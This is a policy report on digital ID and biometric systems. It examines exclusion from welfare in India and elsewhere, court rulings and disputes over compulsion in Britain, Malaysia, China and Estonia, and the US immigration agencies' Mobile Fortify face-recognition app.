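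Even some Chinese authorities deleted data. The city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion records from its pandemic systems and had invited outside auditors and a notary to confirm that nobody could restore them. Residents still had to trust the city about copies held elsewhere. Users of exposure notification apps needed much less trust, because researchers could inspect the published code of many of the apps and see that phones never uploaded the contacts they recorded.

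## Whether digital ID widens or blocks access to public services

Officials in Zhengzhou turned depositors' health codes red on purpose, but a digital ID can also keep people from a service by accident, for instance when a worn fingerprint will not scan. Development bodies reply that digital ID brings in many more people than it shuts out, and makes it harder to steal government aid meant for the poor. The best evidence comes from India, where economists have run two large randomised trials of biometric checks in welfare programmes.

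India's digital ID, Aadhaar, is a 12-digit number linked to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) counts 183 national schemes and 301 state-level uses where people are asked for it. The paper cites a large survey in which 8 per cent of people said Aadhaar was their first ID, and 49 per cent had used it to reach some service for the first time. So Aadhaar has given tens of millions of people a proof of identity they lacked. Whether it had to be biometric is less clear, since a simple card might have served many of them if officials had accepted it.

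### A fingerprint check at a ration shop

India's public distribution system provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people, who collect it each month from a local dealer. Dealers used to record sales in a ledger. Now the dealer typically enters the household's ration card number into a machine and selects the family member who has come. That person presses a finger on a scanner, and the machine sends the print and the person's Aadhaar number to a central server. The server compares the print with the one on record for that number. If they match, the machine logs the sale and the dealer weighs out the grain.

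To collect rations using Aadhaar, a family member must already have their Aadhaar number linked to the ration card. RICE Institute's *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* points out that the machine, the scanner, the internet connection and the remote server must then all work at once. If each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work together only 81 per cent of the time. A second attempt would raise the success rate to 97 per cent, but it may cost a labourer another day's wages, and it would not help people whose fingerprints have worn away through years of manual work. A widow living alone is more exposed to these fingerprint failures than a large family, which can usually find somebody whose finger scans.

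In principle, the server can send a one-time password to a phone instead. But Muralidharan and colleagues found that few ration-card holders had a working number correctly linked to Aadhaar.

Even a flawless fingerprint check stops only some kinds of theft. It makes it harder for a dealer to claim grain for people who do not exist or never came to the shop, but the dealer can still take a customer's fingerprint for 20 kilograms and hand over 18. The check also cannot show whether a household is poor enough to qualify.

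### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested biometric smartcards that did much the same job as Aadhaar-linked payments. The state of Andhra Pradesh used the cards to pay pensions, and to pay wages in a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of work a year. The researchers randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, received the cards. After two years, they compared the areas that had started early with those still waiting. Leakage here means money the government paid out that never reached the intended recipients.

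| Outcome | Jobs scheme | Pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Down 12.7 percentage points (41%) | Down 2.8 percentage points (47%) |
| Money received | Up 24% | Up 5% |
| Time spent collecting a payment | Down 22 minutes (20%) | No significant change |
| Access | Share of households getting work up 7.1 points, from 42% | Enrolment unchanged |
| Card users who preferred the new system | 90% | 93% |

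Workers also got their wages six to ten days sooner. These averages cover everyone in the early areas, where about half of payments still went out without the cards, so they show what a government can achieve with a half-finished system. The estimated fall in leakage from the jobs scheme was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the cards cost to run there.

The government spent no more on wages than before, so the workers' gains came at the expense of corrupt officials. Some officials had been recording work under a real villager's name and keeping the pay. Once they needed the villager's fingerprint, it apparently became easier to provide the work than to fake it.

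The reform also moved payment points closer to people's homes and changed who handled the money. Payments sped up in the villages that switched, even for people without a card, while leakage fell only among people with one. The researchers did not randomise who got a card within a village, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial. But it suggests that fingerprints reduced theft and better organisation reduced delays.

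Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups lost out. At every point in the distribution, from the worst-paid to the best-paid, households in the early areas did at least as well as those at the same point elsewhere. This is reassuring, but some individuals could still have lost out. If one worker's pay rises from 100 rupees to 250 while another's falls from 200 to 100, the lower wage is still 100 and the higher has risen from 200 to 250. The distribution looks better, although the second worker has lost half their pay.

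### Aadhaar in Jharkhand

The same economists later studied Aadhaar checks at ration shops in Jharkhand, a poorer state with weak mobile coverage. They again randomised the rollout, with 87 of 132 sub-districts getting the checks first. In early 2017, leakage was about 20 per cent in the areas still waiting and no lower where dealers had to check fingerprints. Customers needed more trips to collect their grain. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less.

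In July 2017, the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a policy called reconciliation. If a dealer received 10 tonnes and the machine logged sales of only eight, the state would deduct the other two from the next delivery. This ought to make theft pointless. But the state also applied the rule to previous months, when the average dealer in the early areas had built up more than 7.7 tonnes of unsold grain on paper, about a month's supply. Many dealers had already disposed of this grain.

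When the state cut deliveries, dealers passed much of the shortfall on to their customers. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people, 13 per cent of beneficiaries, received no grain. Over the whole period, households received 49 kilograms less for every 100 that the state held back. Dealers and customers complained, and the state dropped the policy within four months. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

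In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi dispute that corruption fell in any meaningful sense. They had surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017 and concluded that the checks caused "pain without gain". They accept that the trial's findings on fingerprints match their own, but dispute the findings on reconciliation, which the economists studied by comparing the months before and after it rather than by using a randomised control group.

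They argue that the state was recovering grain that dealers had already stolen, not preventing new theft. Suppose a dealer steals seven tonnes in spring. In July the state sends nothing, and the dealer hands out three of the stolen tonnes to placate customers. Leakage, measured as grain sent minus grain customers receive, is minus three tonnes for July, although the dealer has kept the other four.

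Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defended their method in a reply also called *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They had argued that reconciliation would have done less harm if the state had written off the old stocks, because disruption was milder in areas where dealers had used the machines for only two months. That is plausible, but nobody tried a write-off during the study. Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the researchers had stopped collecting data. On their evidence, reconciliation recovered some grain but did serious harm. Four chaotic months of data cannot show whether theft would have stayed lower.

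### Why the results differed

Fingerprint checks could stop the fraud in Andhra Pradesh, because officials there were claiming wages in other people's names. But in Jharkhand, at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake, and much of the theft was *katauti*, the cut a dealer takes from each customer's ration. Khera told The Wire that most households in the 2017 survey received exactly as much grain after the checks began as before.

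When the technology failed, Andhra Pradesh could also pay people once staff had taken a fingerprint on paper or a trusted local official had vouched for them. Jharkhand relied mainly on one-time passwords, which most customers could not use. Before reconciliation, a dealer there could still give grain to a widow whose prints did not scan, because the state would replace it, but afterwards the dealer would have had to bear the loss.

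Officials also had different goals. In Andhra Pradesh, the money that no longer leaked went to workers and pensioners. Reconciliation, by contrast, was meant to reduce the grain the state sent out, so any failure to record a genuine customer counted as a saving. Muralidharan and colleagues now advise governments to put improvements for recipients first, provide offline fallbacks, and measure exclusion as it happens.

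The two trials took place in different states and programmes, so neither isolates the effect of a fallback. But the Andhra Pradesh results show that a government can reduce fraud without requiring a successful scan every time.

### Cancelled cards and claimed savings

A speaker at a consultation described in LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) said that only 15 paise of each rupee reached the intended recipient in 1985, and that the full rupee does now. Paying benefits directly into bank accounts removes some opportunities for theft. In one study that Muralidharan and colleagues cite, authenticated payments reduced the diversion of subsidised cooking gas to the black market by 15 to 19 per cent, chiefly by eliminating fake accounts. Burt reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (2026) that the government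 required biometric checks for subsidised refills from 1 October.

Savings claims are less reliable when they rest on the number of beneficiaries removed. If a state cancels 100,000 ration cards worth 500 rupees a month each, it spends 50 million rupees less a month. But if only a tenth of the cards were fake, 5 million of that is prevented fraud and the other 45 million is the value of food taken from real households.

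Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, and in September 2017 it listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements. The state's figures that year ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million cancelled cards. Drèze and colleagues point out that, according to the economists' data, most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. The unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and the state had not told them why they had lost their rations.

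Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old whose family had lost its ration card, died on 28 September 2017 after going hungry for a long time. The state government blamed malaria. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, attributes more than twenty deaths in Jharkhand to the loss of rations after the state made Aadhaar compulsory. Hunger and illness often kill together, so it is hard to prove that any one of these people would have lived with a ration card. Failing to give a family the food it is entitled to is a serious failure even without that proof, and is much easier to establish.

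Governments have continued to remove people from ration rolls on a large scale. Official figures in Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) add up to 24.9 million cards deleted since 2020. Some of the holders had presumably died, moved or become ineligible, but the article names electronic identity checks (e-KYC) as a major reason. In Odisha, according to IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion*, the government suspended rice for more than two million eligible people who had not completed the check.

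Even Andhra Pradesh, where the smartcards had worked well, removed nearly 7.8 million workers from the jobs scheme during the 2022–23 rollout of Aadhaar-based payments, according to LibTech India (2025), a group that monitors welfare delivery. In late 2025, officials across India deleted another 2.7 million workers in about a month. A senior official told Millennium Post (*Massive spike in MGNREGS deletions as 27 lakh workers removed*) that the deletions were routine and e-KYC had not caused them. The timing suggests otherwise, but only tracing a sample of the deleted workers would settle the question, as the economists did with ration cards in Jharkhand.

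### Face checks for food and work

Indian welfare offices have begun to check faces as well as fingerprints, which avoids the problem of worn fingerprints but creates others. In July 2025, the government made face matching compulsory for the take-home food that village childcare centres give pregnant women, new mothers and small children. A worker photographs the woman with a phone, and software compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph.

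Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 childcare workers in three states for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. One mother in Jharkhand lost her food ten weeks after giving birth because the software could not match her with a photograph taken eight years earlier, when she was 18. The password she needed to fix this went to her husband's phone in Delhi. A pregnant, anaemic woman in Bihar went without rations for four months. She had travelled twice to update her photograph, but the server was down both times.

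Nationally, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people (59 per cent) had received food through a face match by the end of 2025. Rizwan describes the others as locked out, but some may have received food without a scan, and some centres had no food to give. By June 2026, the government reported a match rate of 97.87 per cent, which left 932,322 people unmatched. In Arunachal Pradesh, a quarter of beneficiaries were unmatched. When two members of parliament asked how many people had missed out on food because of failed checks, the ministry did not say, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026).

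Removing people who fail can also raise the match rate. Childcare workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to delete three or four women per centre who could not pass and enrol others who could. The June figure covers 43.7 million people, 3.6 million fewer than in December. If all 3.6 million left the list because they could not pass, the match rate with them included would have been about 90 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because the two totals may count different groups and women regularly leave the programme as their children grow. The ministry could resolve the question by publishing how many people each centre removed and why.

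The government has added fallbacks. The app can match faces offline, a woman can nominate someone else to collect her food, and since February 2026 pregnant women and new mothers have been able to use other documents if a supervisor approves. These measures should mainly help people who still come to the centre. In *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*, Della Lena and Crispino found from seven interviews that some eligible women had stopped coming because the procedure so often failed.

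India's rural jobs scheme recorded a worker's attendance each day only if software matched their photograph to an Aadhaar-linked picture, so an error could cost someone a day's pay. NREGA Sangharsh Morcha (2026), a workers' rights coalition, released figures from LibTech India showing that 9.5 million active workers, 9.5 per cent of the total, had not completed e-KYC. LibTech India (2026) found that in some places people who could not complete e-KYC or the face check were refused work. Migrants were at particular risk because they could be away when officials came to the village to verify workers.

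All this would be easier to defend if the checks had stopped a lot of fraud, but the ministry responsible for the food programme has published no figures on how much they have stopped. Nobody has run a randomised trial of face checks, as researchers have for smartcards and fingerprints.

### Pensions and health care in Uganda

In Uganda, people have lost services mainly because they could not get a correct ID card. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan organisations, estimated that up to a third of adults had no national ID card. Health centres often asked for one, and women told the researchers that staff had turned them away. The state pension for people aged 80 and over also depended on the card. The report estimated that at least 50,000 older people were missing out because they had no card or theirs contained a mistake,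 such as a birth date that put them under 80.

The organisations were campaigning against the requirement, and their interviews cannot show how often clinics refused patients. The pension problem is easier to verify because it arises from the register. Many people born in the 1930s have no birth certificate, so enrolment officers had to guess their ages, and the pension office then treated the guesses as fact. A better fingerprint scanner would not fix this error, so these people need a quick way to correct the record and, in the meantime, a pension office that accepts other evidence, such as a baptism card or the word of a village elder.

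### People without documents or smartphones in Britain

British people still mostly prove who they are with passports and driving licences, and not everyone has one. In the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of residents of England and Wales held no passport. According to surveys by Ofcom, the communications regulator, more than nine in ten adults have a smartphone, but the share is considerably lower among people over 75. A phone-based ID obtained by scanning a passport would exclude anyone who lacked a smartphone or a passport.

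GOV.UK Verify, an earlier British scheme, let people prove their identity online through private companies, which checked documents and credit records. In 2019, the National Audit Office found that only 38 per cent of the Universal Credit claimants who tried to use it succeeded. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes, who are less likely to have a passport or a long credit history. Most of those who failed could still claim by taking their papers to a jobcentre. This took up government staff time, but it did not leave people without an income, as a failed scan can in Jharkhand.

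Elections are a stricter test of access, because a voter without accepted photo ID cannot vote in person. At the 2024 general election, about 0.08 per cent of people who tried to vote at a polling station could not do so for this reason. This figure excludes anyone who stayed at home because they knew they had no ID, just as India's match rates exclude the women who have stopped coming to the centre.

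### When an ID database leaks

In July 2021, Estonian police arrested a man who had downloaded photographs of 286,438 people, more than a fifth of the population, from a government identity database. He already had their names and personal codes, and he exploited a flaw in a service that let people retrieve their own picture. He could not use anyone's digital ID with the photographs, because that required a cryptographic key and a PIN, so nobody needed a new card. But anyone with copies of the photographs could use them to identify Estonians by face recognition.

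A stolen fingerprint is more useful to a thief in a system where a fingerprint and a number are enough to prove identity. Indian police have arrested gangs who copied fingerprints from land records, moulded them in silicone and used them to withdraw money from Aadhaar-linked bank accounts. Other offices had published those records online, so the gangs did not have to break into the central database.

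## Whether digital ID should be compulsory

People who doubt that a government can keep their fingerprints safe can protect themselves only by staying out of the database, which a compulsory ID does not allow. But "compulsory" can mean several things, and an ID can become hard to refuse even if no law requires it.

### What compulsion can mean

Some countries make enrolment compulsory. Germans must own an identity card or passport from the age of 16, but they don't generally have to carry it. Belgians must carry theirs from 15. Britain required people to show a card during the Second World War and for some years afterwards. In December 1950, Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman who had stopped his car. The Lord Chief Justice upheld his conviction but criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law passed for the war, and the government abolished the cards in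 1952.

A government can also make ID a condition of something people need, such as a job or a food ration. People can then legally refuse the ID, but they have to go without what it gives access to. An ID that is optional in law can also become compulsory in practice if the alternatives disappear or become too slow to use.

Requiring people to show the police an ID card gives officers a reason to stop them. Requiring digital ID for work creates a different risk, because the state can shut someone out of a job by cancelling their credential or getting their record wrong. A promise that the police will never ask to see an ID addresses only the first risk.

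### The British plan of September 2025

The UK government's *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK* promised that nobody would have to carry the ID, which would be free and stored on a phone, but said it would be mandatory for right-to-work checks by 2029. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that people without one would not be able to work in the country, according to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’*. A government source told Full Fact that the requirement would apply to British citizens, but not to people who had no job and did not want one, such as retirees (*Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs*, 2026).

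Ministers made three arguments for the plan. The first was that a digital credential is hard to forge. Mike Tapp, the migration minister, described visiting a car wash whose owner had relied on a fraudulent passport when hiring an illegal worker. The second was that digital checks would record which businesses carry them out, so the Home Office could look more closely at those that don't. The third was that a free ID would help some people who struggle to prove who they are. The UK government's *Digital ID scheme* (2025) estimated that 10 per cent of citizens had never had a passport.

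The new duty would have fallen mainly on people who were allowed to work. The National Audit Office explains that workers who are not British or Irish citizens already prove their status with a digital code, which the employer enters on a Home Office website. British and Irish citizens could use a passport or, in many cases, a birth certificate. The plan would therefore have closed one loophole that lets someone with no right to work pose as a citizen using forged or borrowed papers.

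In *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Dunlop and Rutter write that ministers never explained why employers who ignore the paper checks would be more diligent with a digital ID. The best answer is that digital checks would leave a record, so a business with 20 staff and no recorded checks would stand out. But the government could have had much of this benefit without issuing an ID to anyone. Private companies already run about five million digital right-to-work checks a year, and MPs later recommended that the Home Office arrange to get intelligence from those companies.

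### The retreat of January 2026

The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* has 2,984,193 signatures, according to its official page. The petition called the plan a step towards "mass surveillance and digital control". The MP who opened Parliament's debate on the petition in December called the plan "fundamentally un-British", according to Westminster Brief.

In January the government backed down and said that other digital proof, including biometric passports, would also be accepted. Darren Jones, the minister in charge, told the Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that employers would have to check digitally from 2029, but that a new employee could scan a passport through a private company and never hold a government digital ID. The change also eased a problem in Northern Ireland, where people have the right to identify as British, Irish or both, and some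 would have objected to a compulsory British ID.

The retreat left some compulsion in place. A birth certificate has no chip to scan, so a citizen who relies on one today might have to get a passport or a digital ID before starting a new job. Horton (2026), in *Government warned digital ID ‘fiasco’ damaged public trust*, reports that the committee raised this concern in May and asked for support for people without documents.

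In *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee mostly blamed the way the government had made policy. Ministers had announced the scheme without consulting the public or working out how it would operate, and they still had no estimate of its cost. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had estimated the cost at £1.8 billion over three years, which ministers disputed without offering their own figure. The committee also wanted Parliament to approve any significant extension of the ID, so that its growth would be "not a slippery slope, rather a staircase" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Government digital ID launch was a fiasco, report finds*).

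### Why Burnham cancelled it

Andy Burnham dropped the scheme just before becoming prime minister in July 2026. A spokesperson said the money would go to priorities such as the cost of living (Bruce, 2026, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*). Dunlop and Rutter reply that there was little to redirect, because the government had never set aside funds for the scheme. They also expect right-to-work checks to become digital anyway.

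Campaigners can fairly claim some credit for the January retreat. The petition was explicitly about surveillance, and the Home Affairs Committee received about 3,500 statements from the public, most of them hostile. But by July the ID was voluntary, so the objection to compulsion was much weaker, and Burnham's stated reasons concerned money and priorities. Days after the launch, he had also warned that the scheme could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing, as had the identity cards he worked on as a junior minister in the 2000s.

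The episode also does not show that British people reject identity cards in principle. A commentary from Bangor University cites an Ipsos survey from August 2025, a month before the announcement, in which 57 per cent supported a national ID card scheme. Support for digital ID then fell sharply. Some people presumably disliked the compulsion, others the lack of a convincing reason for it, and others Starmer, who was unpopular by then. The polls do not show how much each of these mattered. Because the government never finished a design, the public never got to judge a compulsory ID with strong privacy protection.

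The National Audit Office had largely finished its study of digital identity before the cancellation and published it in September as lessons for later governments. It advises them to settle an ID's purpose, costs and links to existing records before building the technology. It also found that, outside countries with a history of mandatory identity systems, digital ID succeeds when people find it useful. Britain issued fewer than 15,000 identity cards under its 2006–10 scheme, whereas more than 45 million people have registered for NHS Login, which gives patients online access to health services.

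High registration doesn't prove that people are happy with a system, though. Jo White, a Labour MP, told Jones that she had recently used the government's One Login system twice and that people were being drawn into it "because it is the only way".

### India's Supreme Court on Aadhaar

Courts have had to decide how far a constitution allows digital ID to be compulsory. India's Supreme Court ruled on Aadhaar, the country's biometric ID number, in September 2018. It had held a year earlier that the constitution protects privacy, so Aadhaar had to pass a proportionality test much like the European one.

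Four of the five judges upheld the core of the scheme, allowing the state to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns. The majority reasoned that Aadhaar collected little information and helped poor people get food, which the constitution also protects. They accepted a success rate of 99.76 per cent for authentication and argued that scrapping the system would hurt far more people than it would help. Even at that rate, authentication would fail for nearly two million of the 800 million people who receive subsidised grain.

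The same judges struck down several other uses. The government had told everyone to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar to prevent money laundering, and the majority objected that this treated every resident as a suspect. The majority also found that an order to link mobile phone numbers had no proper basis in law. Private companies could no longer demand Aadhaar by contract, schools could not require it for admission, and the authority had to delete authentication records after six months instead of five years.

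Justice D.Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act. The government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block, although the Act did much more than authorise spending. He also found that the state had not shown that less intrusive ID would fail, that no independent regulator oversaw the system, and that a person's right to food should not depend on the probability that a scanner works. The ration-shop trials in Jharkhand support the last objection.

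Parliament soon relaxed the limits on private companies, amending the law in 2019 to let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who chose to use it.

### Jamaica and Kenya

Jamaica's Supreme Court went further than India's. In April 2019, three judges unanimously struck down an entire national ID law before enrolment had begun. The law would have made it a crime for residents to refuse to register and hand over biometric data. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent. Jamaica's constitution allows the state to limit rights only when it can demonstrably justify doing so, and the judges found that the government had not shown why everyone had to be in the database. They also held that the law discriminated against Jamaicans, who would have needed the ID for public services while some foreigners could use other documents. In 2021, Parliament passed a replacement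 that made enrolment voluntary.

In January 2020, Kenya's High Court accepted that a national biometric register could serve the public interest, but told the government not to proceed with its system until it had a comprehensive legal framework for the data. The government had already registered about 37 million people for Huduma Namba, a single number linked to biometric data, and officials had said that people would need it for public services. The court also struck down the power to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. Members of the Nubian minority, who often struggle to get identity papers, had argued that the system would shut them out, and the court agreed that the rules had to deal with that risk. In October 2021, another judge stopped the rollout of the Huduma Namba cards because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data.

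| Court | People enrolled | Compulsion at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2018 | About 1.2 billion | Condition of welfare, tax filing, bank accounts and phones | Upheld for welfare and tax |
| Jamaica, 2019 | None | Duty to enrol, with a criminal penalty | Whole law struck down |
| Kenya, 2020 | About 37 million | Expected condition of public services | Paused until safeguards were in place |

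All three courts agreed that collecting biometric data interferes with privacy, that the state must justify doing so, and that identifying people is a legitimate aim. None ruled out compulsory ID altogether. They differed mainly over how much proof of necessity to demand and what to do about missing safeguards. The Indian majority largely trusted the government's evidence and corrected the law in its ruling, the Kenyan judges made the government wait until safeguards were in place, and the Jamaican judges thought the law could not be fixed.

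The courts were also more lenient towards systems that had already enrolled more people. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Jamaica's law was unusually harsh. But Jamaica's court could strike down the law without disrupting anyone, whereas striking down Aadhaar would have disrupted payments to hundreds of millions of people. Opponents of a compulsory ID therefore have good reason to sue before enrolment starts.

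### Rules that keep ID optional

Under the EU regulation on digital identity wallets, using one is voluntary. Access to services, jobs and business must not be "restricted or made disadvantageous" for people without a wallet, and other existing ways to prove identity must remain available. A member state could not make the wallet the only way to prove a right to work, which is what Starmer planned for the British ID.

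A requirement to offer an alternative is weak if the alternative can also be digital. A bank that closes its branches and accepts either the wallet or its own app seems to comply, but that is little help to a customer without a smartphone. Campaigners therefore ask for a right to use non-digital ID. Big Brother Watch (2026) argued in its response to the British consultation that without this right, a voluntary scheme could become "mandatory by stealth". When pubs and shops in England and Wales began to accept digital proof of age in September, the group asked the government to ban them from requiring it.

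On 28 September 2025, two days after the British announcement, Swiss voters approved a free, voluntary electronic ID with 50.4 per cent of the vote. The margin was about 21,000 votes out of 2.7 million. In 2021, 64 per cent had rejected an earlier version that was also voluntary, so making the ID voluntary had not been enough to win a majority. The main changes in the 2025 version were that the state would issue the ID, rather than private companies, and that the data would stay on the user's phone.

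### How Malaysia's optional ID spread

Years of small decisions by separate offices can erode a rule that an ID is voluntary. Malaysia's MyDigital ID, a government login for online services, is an example. Liang wrote in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* (September 2026) that the login was becoming essential to more and more services.

In May, MyDigital ID became the only way to log in to the road transport department's app, which has 14 million users (Paul Tan's Automotive News, 2026, *MyDigital ID will be sole MyJPJ login effective May 1*). The department had postponed the change for months, and it kept other channels for permanent residents and a guest mode that needs no login. In October the government was preparing the system for age checks on social media. It can handle 11,000 logins a second, enough for every Malaysian to log in within an hour (Idris, 2026, *MyDigital ID mampu kendali 11,000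 log masuk sesaat*). Later that month officials were considering identity and age checks for online games such as Roblox (McConvey, 2026, *Malaysia considers extending age verification to online gaming*).

Free Malaysia Today's *MyDigital ID financial integration under way, says ministry* (2026) reports the finance ministry's reply on 4 December to a senator who wanted to make the ID compulsory in finance to combat AI-driven scams. The ministry said it was still testing the system with financial institutions and wanted to integrate it safely before considering any broader requirement.

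Each step has a sensible reason, such as security, child protection or fraud prevention. Together they could leave an adult who refuses the ID with few convenient ways to drive, bank or use social media, though parliament would never have voted for that result. The Star's *MyDigital ID hits 14.2 million registrations with over 82 million logins* (2026) reports that 14.2 million people had registered by mid-October and that the system had recorded 82.75 million logins since 2024. That is fewer than six logins each on average. Many people may have registered only recently, but the figure suggests that a lot of users signed up because one service required it.

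Technical faults are also more serious when people depend on a digital ID. When Malaysia redesigned its physical identity card in September, online registration for MyDigital ID did not yet support the new card, according to SoyaCincau's *New MyKad hits another snag* (2026).

### China's network number

China has required internet platforms to verify users' identities for years, usually through a phone number. In July 2025 it introduced an optional alternative. A user gives an identity document and a face scan to an app backed by the police ministry and receives a "network number", which platforms can accept without learning the user's name.

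This can protect people from companies, since a shop or game that never receives an identity number cannot leak it. It does so by giving the state a central role. The police could already ask each platform who a user was, but a single service can see which platforms a person signs up to and could lock that person out of all of them at once. In a post that soon disappeared from Chinese social media, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the 2024 draft to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity.

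People can refuse the network number but must still prove who they are by some other means. A law that protects only the right to refuse a particular ID therefore does little for anonymity.

### Estonia's answer

Estonians find much of this alarm puzzling. Citizens who live there must have an identity card from age 15, and since 2002 the card has carried a chip for logging in and signing documents. Most people rely on it, and Estonia remains a democracy with strong civil liberties. Compulsion also has practical advantages. When everyone has the same card, public offices can design services around it, and nobody looks suspicious for having one.

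The National Audit Office attributes much of the card's value to the systems around it, including data sharing between departments, electronic signatures and a log that lets citizens see when officials have opened their records. The log deters snooping because an official who looks up a neighbour may have to explain why. However, citizens can discover misuse only after it has happened, and only if the government records every access honestly.

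Estonia's compulsion is also limited, because people must hold the card but can have its digital functions suspended and keep it as an ordinary identity document. Being able to suspend those functions also helped the government in 2017, when researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 cards. The government suspended the digital certificates until people had updated them, while the cards remained valid as physical ID.

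Estonia shows that a compulsory ID can coexist with a free society. It is weaker evidence that a country without a tradition of compulsory ID should introduce one, since Estonians had two decades to see how their government behaved with the card. The Bangor commentary suggests that Britain might have built similar trust by starting with a voluntary ID. Malaysia shows the risk that public services will later stop accepting the alternatives to a voluntary ID. A legislature can reduce that risk by requiring its own vote before any service does so.

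## How states have extended face recognition to new targets

Face recognition often spreads the way Malaysia's digital ID did, through decisions by separate offices and without a vote in parliament. Campaigners predict that governments will introduce the technology to catch dangerous criminals, then use it against petty offenders, migrants and protesters. In the best-documented recent case, US immigration agents have taken systems built for airports and border crossings onto city streets.

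### Mobile Fortify

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used the phone app Mobile Fortify since about June 2025. The app can scan faces and fingerprints. After a face scan, it shows the person's biographical details and any order for their removal, according to Cox (2026) in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

Much of the public detail about the app comes from the complaint in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January. They allege that the app searches several Department of Homeland Security (DHS) databases. One holds photographs for checking travellers, including passport and visa pictures. Another covers people the Border Patrol has caught, and a third, called IDENT, holds immigration histories.

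Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the total at more than 1.2 billion face images, while Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere* gives 200 million. The larger figure may cover every image in the databases and the smaller one only those that a search compares. Even with 200 million images, false matches are hard to avoid. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a search for somebody who was not in the database would still produce at least one false match about 18 per cent of the time.

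The app therefore suggests who someone might be. According to Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*, WIRED reported from internal records that the app does not verify identities, although DHS had presented it as a way to identify people. Cox writes that it has already made mistakes. Such mistakes matter more if officers treat a match as conclusive, as EPIC and its co-signatories feared they would.

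Illinois and Chicago contrast the app with the Traveler Verification Service, the border system that supplies some of its photographs.

| | Traveler Verification Service | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Where agents use it | Ports of entry and exit | Anywhere |
| Whose faces they scan | Travellers | Anyone agents "encounter", and that person's associates |
| Can US citizens refuse? | Yes | No |
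| How long DHS keeps citizens' photographs | Until it has confirmed their identity | 15 years |

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* had already reported the last two points about Mobile Fortify, based on an internal DHS document.

The complaint alleges that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, which works out at roughly 450 to 500 scans a day since its launch. It does not state how many of the people scanned were citizens or how many scans led to an arrest. It describes three scans of people who said they were citizens. In one, masked agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One teenager said he was 16 and a citizen but had no ID on him, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

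Agents have also used the app on American protesters, according to Bloomberg News. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* adds that agents in Chicago photographed and filmed bystanders and demonstrators, though the complaint does not claim that they ran all the images through face recognition. People who observe ICE operations have sued in Maine, where court records show how ICE's data on its subjects can be used in border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Someone who films an arrest might therefore face extra questions when returning from abroad.

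### The rules DHS dropped

Castillo writes that ICE had previously limited its face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. In September 2023, DHS adopted a department-wide policy, Directive 026-11. It required officials to test the software for bias and have oversight offices review each use, and it barred enforcement action based on a match alone. Citizens could opt out only when the purpose was not law enforcement, so the teenager in Aurora might not have had the right to refuse under the directive.

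DHS rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025. It approved Mobile Fortify in May, after dismantling its central privacy reviews, according to the WIRED report that Techdirt quotes. The app was in use about a month later. The department needed no new law and little new data, because it already had the photographs and only its own rules restricted their use.

DHS told the Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight", with "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. But the department keeps images of citizens' faces for 15 years, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on retention.

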